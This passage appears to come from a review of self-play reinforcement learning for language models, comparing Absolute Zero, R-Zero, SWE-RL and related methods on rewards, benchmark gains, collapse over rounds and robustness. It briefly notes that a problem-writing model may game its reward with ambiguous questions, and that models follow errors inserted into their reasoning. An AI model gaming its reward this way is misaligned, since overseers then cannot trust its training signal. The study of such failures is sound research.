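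For the first two types of problem, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. For the third type, the model writes new inputs for an earlier program. The training system rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs when run twice. Because Python computes the outputs and checks the solutions, the labels stay correct however difficult the problems become. In the second type, any input that produces the right output counts as correct. In the third, the solution is a new program, which must also work on inputs that the model has not seen.

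The reward for proposing a problem is 1 minus the pass rate, or zero if the model always or never solves it. This favours harder problems than R-Zero does:

| Successful attempts | Variance p(1 − p) | Reward in R-Zero | Reward in Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

For R-Zero, "successful" here means matching the majority.

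Zhao and colleagues tested their models on standard programming and mathematics benchmarks, although the training problems were all about code. The scores below are averages before and after training:

| Model | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
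| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter Coder model's combined score was 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of its size, which had trained on human-written problems. The comparison is not quite even, because the earlier models started from several versions of Qwen2.5. When the two methods both started from Llama, training on human-written mathematics problems did slightly better than Absolute Zero in both subjects.

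Training the model to propose problems contributed little. Zhao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model had an overall score of 39.8 before training, 45.4 when it was trained only to solve problems and prompted to propose them, and 46.8 when it was trained to do both. Most of the gain therefore came from practice on plentiful problems with reliable answers.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) raises the wider concern that data contamination makes gains from reinforcement learning unreliable. A benchmark is contaminated if its problems were in the model's training data. Most of the experiments described here used Qwen models and public benchmarks, so some of the gains may reflect answers the models had already seen.

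Similar methods now train models to repair software. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a model inserts a bug into a working program and weakens the tests so that they no longer catch it. A solver then tries to repair the program, and a failed repair can become part of a new, harder problem. The paper reports improvements at resolving issues described in ordinary language, although the training problems contained no such descriptions.

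*SWE-growth* (2026) adds a teacher model with fixed weights, which attempts the same repairs as the student. This could help distinguish difficult bugs from impossible ones. Tests are a weaker check than the one in Absolute Zero, because a faulty repair can pass an incomplete set of tests.

### Whether the gains last

Other groups have also seen R-Zero's scores fall when training continues. *R-Diverse* (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds on the smaller Qwen model, and after the third round the mathematics average fell from 49.1 to 42.9. The larger model also peaked early and declined to 53.1. With R-Diverse's own method, which aims to make the problems more varied, both models were still improving after five rounds, when the smaller averaged 52.6 and the larger 56.5. The paper is not a neutral source because it proposes a competing method, but its rerun agrees with the fall that Huang and colleagues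 observed in round 4.

Some later methods level off instead. *π-Play* (2026), which adds a teacher with privileged information, made most of its gains in the first of three rounds. One of its three models then fell from 250 to 249.7 on the combined score, and the other two improved slightly.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) notes that several groups have reported gains that stall or reverse over many rounds. One explanation it cites is that the model that writes the problems learns to earn its reward without writing useful ones. For example, an R-Zero Challenger could do this by writing ambiguous questions.

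The problems can also lose their variety. In a Stanford student project, reported in a *CS224R Final Report*, the model that proposed arithmetic puzzles came to concentrate on one hard difficulty level. The model that solved them reached 40.5% accuracy, compared with 59.0% after ordinary training. This is one small experiment, but the solver's accuracy fell steadily during the curriculum training.

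The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a systematic study that found two conditions for keeping this kind of training stable: control over which problems enter the training set, and a reward tied to something outside the model. Training usually collapsed if either condition failed. Absolute Zero meets the second condition by running code. This may be why one model can play both roles there, while the single-model version of R-Zero declined after its first round.

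In R-Zero, the reward depends on how consistent the Solver's answers are. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) also rewards problems on which several versions of the Solver give different answers. Disagreement between versions may be a better sign of difficulty than one model's uncertainty, but it still doesn't show which answer is right.

### Whether the models become harder to mislead

Pikus, Huang, Zhao and their colleagues tested their models on ordinary benchmarks, with no altered problems or added misleading text, so their experiments show a gain in capability but not in robustness. Pikus and colleagues use the word "robustness" for the AIME result, but those questions are only harder and were not chosen to make this model fail.

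The rewards in R-Zero and Absolute Zero are a reason to doubt that training with them would make a model more robust. If the Solver in R-Zero gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, the Challenger gets no reward for the problem, and the filter removes it as too easy. In Absolute Zero, a problem that the model never solves also gets no reward. An adversary looks for these consistent errors, but both methods steer training away from them. Self-play in Go left a similar gap, because both sides misjudged the same positions.

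*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) argues that rewarding correct final answers does not teach a model when to distrust the text in its context. It cites tests by Li and Goyal, who took questions that strong mathematics models had answered correctly and inserted a short distraction or error into the correct reasoning. The models often continued from the error instead of questioning it, and larger models sometimes did worse. Such misleading text could come from a careless user or another model working on the same task.

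*Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) trains a model by giving it reasoning that already contains a mistake and rewarding it for reaching the right answer. The paper compares training on calculation errors, logical errors and a mixture of both with ordinary reinforcement learning, and tests each approach on 100 mathematics problems with flawed reasoning. The standard error of a score on such a small test can reach 5 percentage points, so it can detect only large differences in robustness.

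*Beyond Correctness* (2026) rewards reasoning that a different model can also use to reach the right answer. On the MATH-500 benchmark, this matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning with about 40% as many training steps. This speeds up learning, but reasoning that helps another model could still go wrong when someone inserts an error into it.
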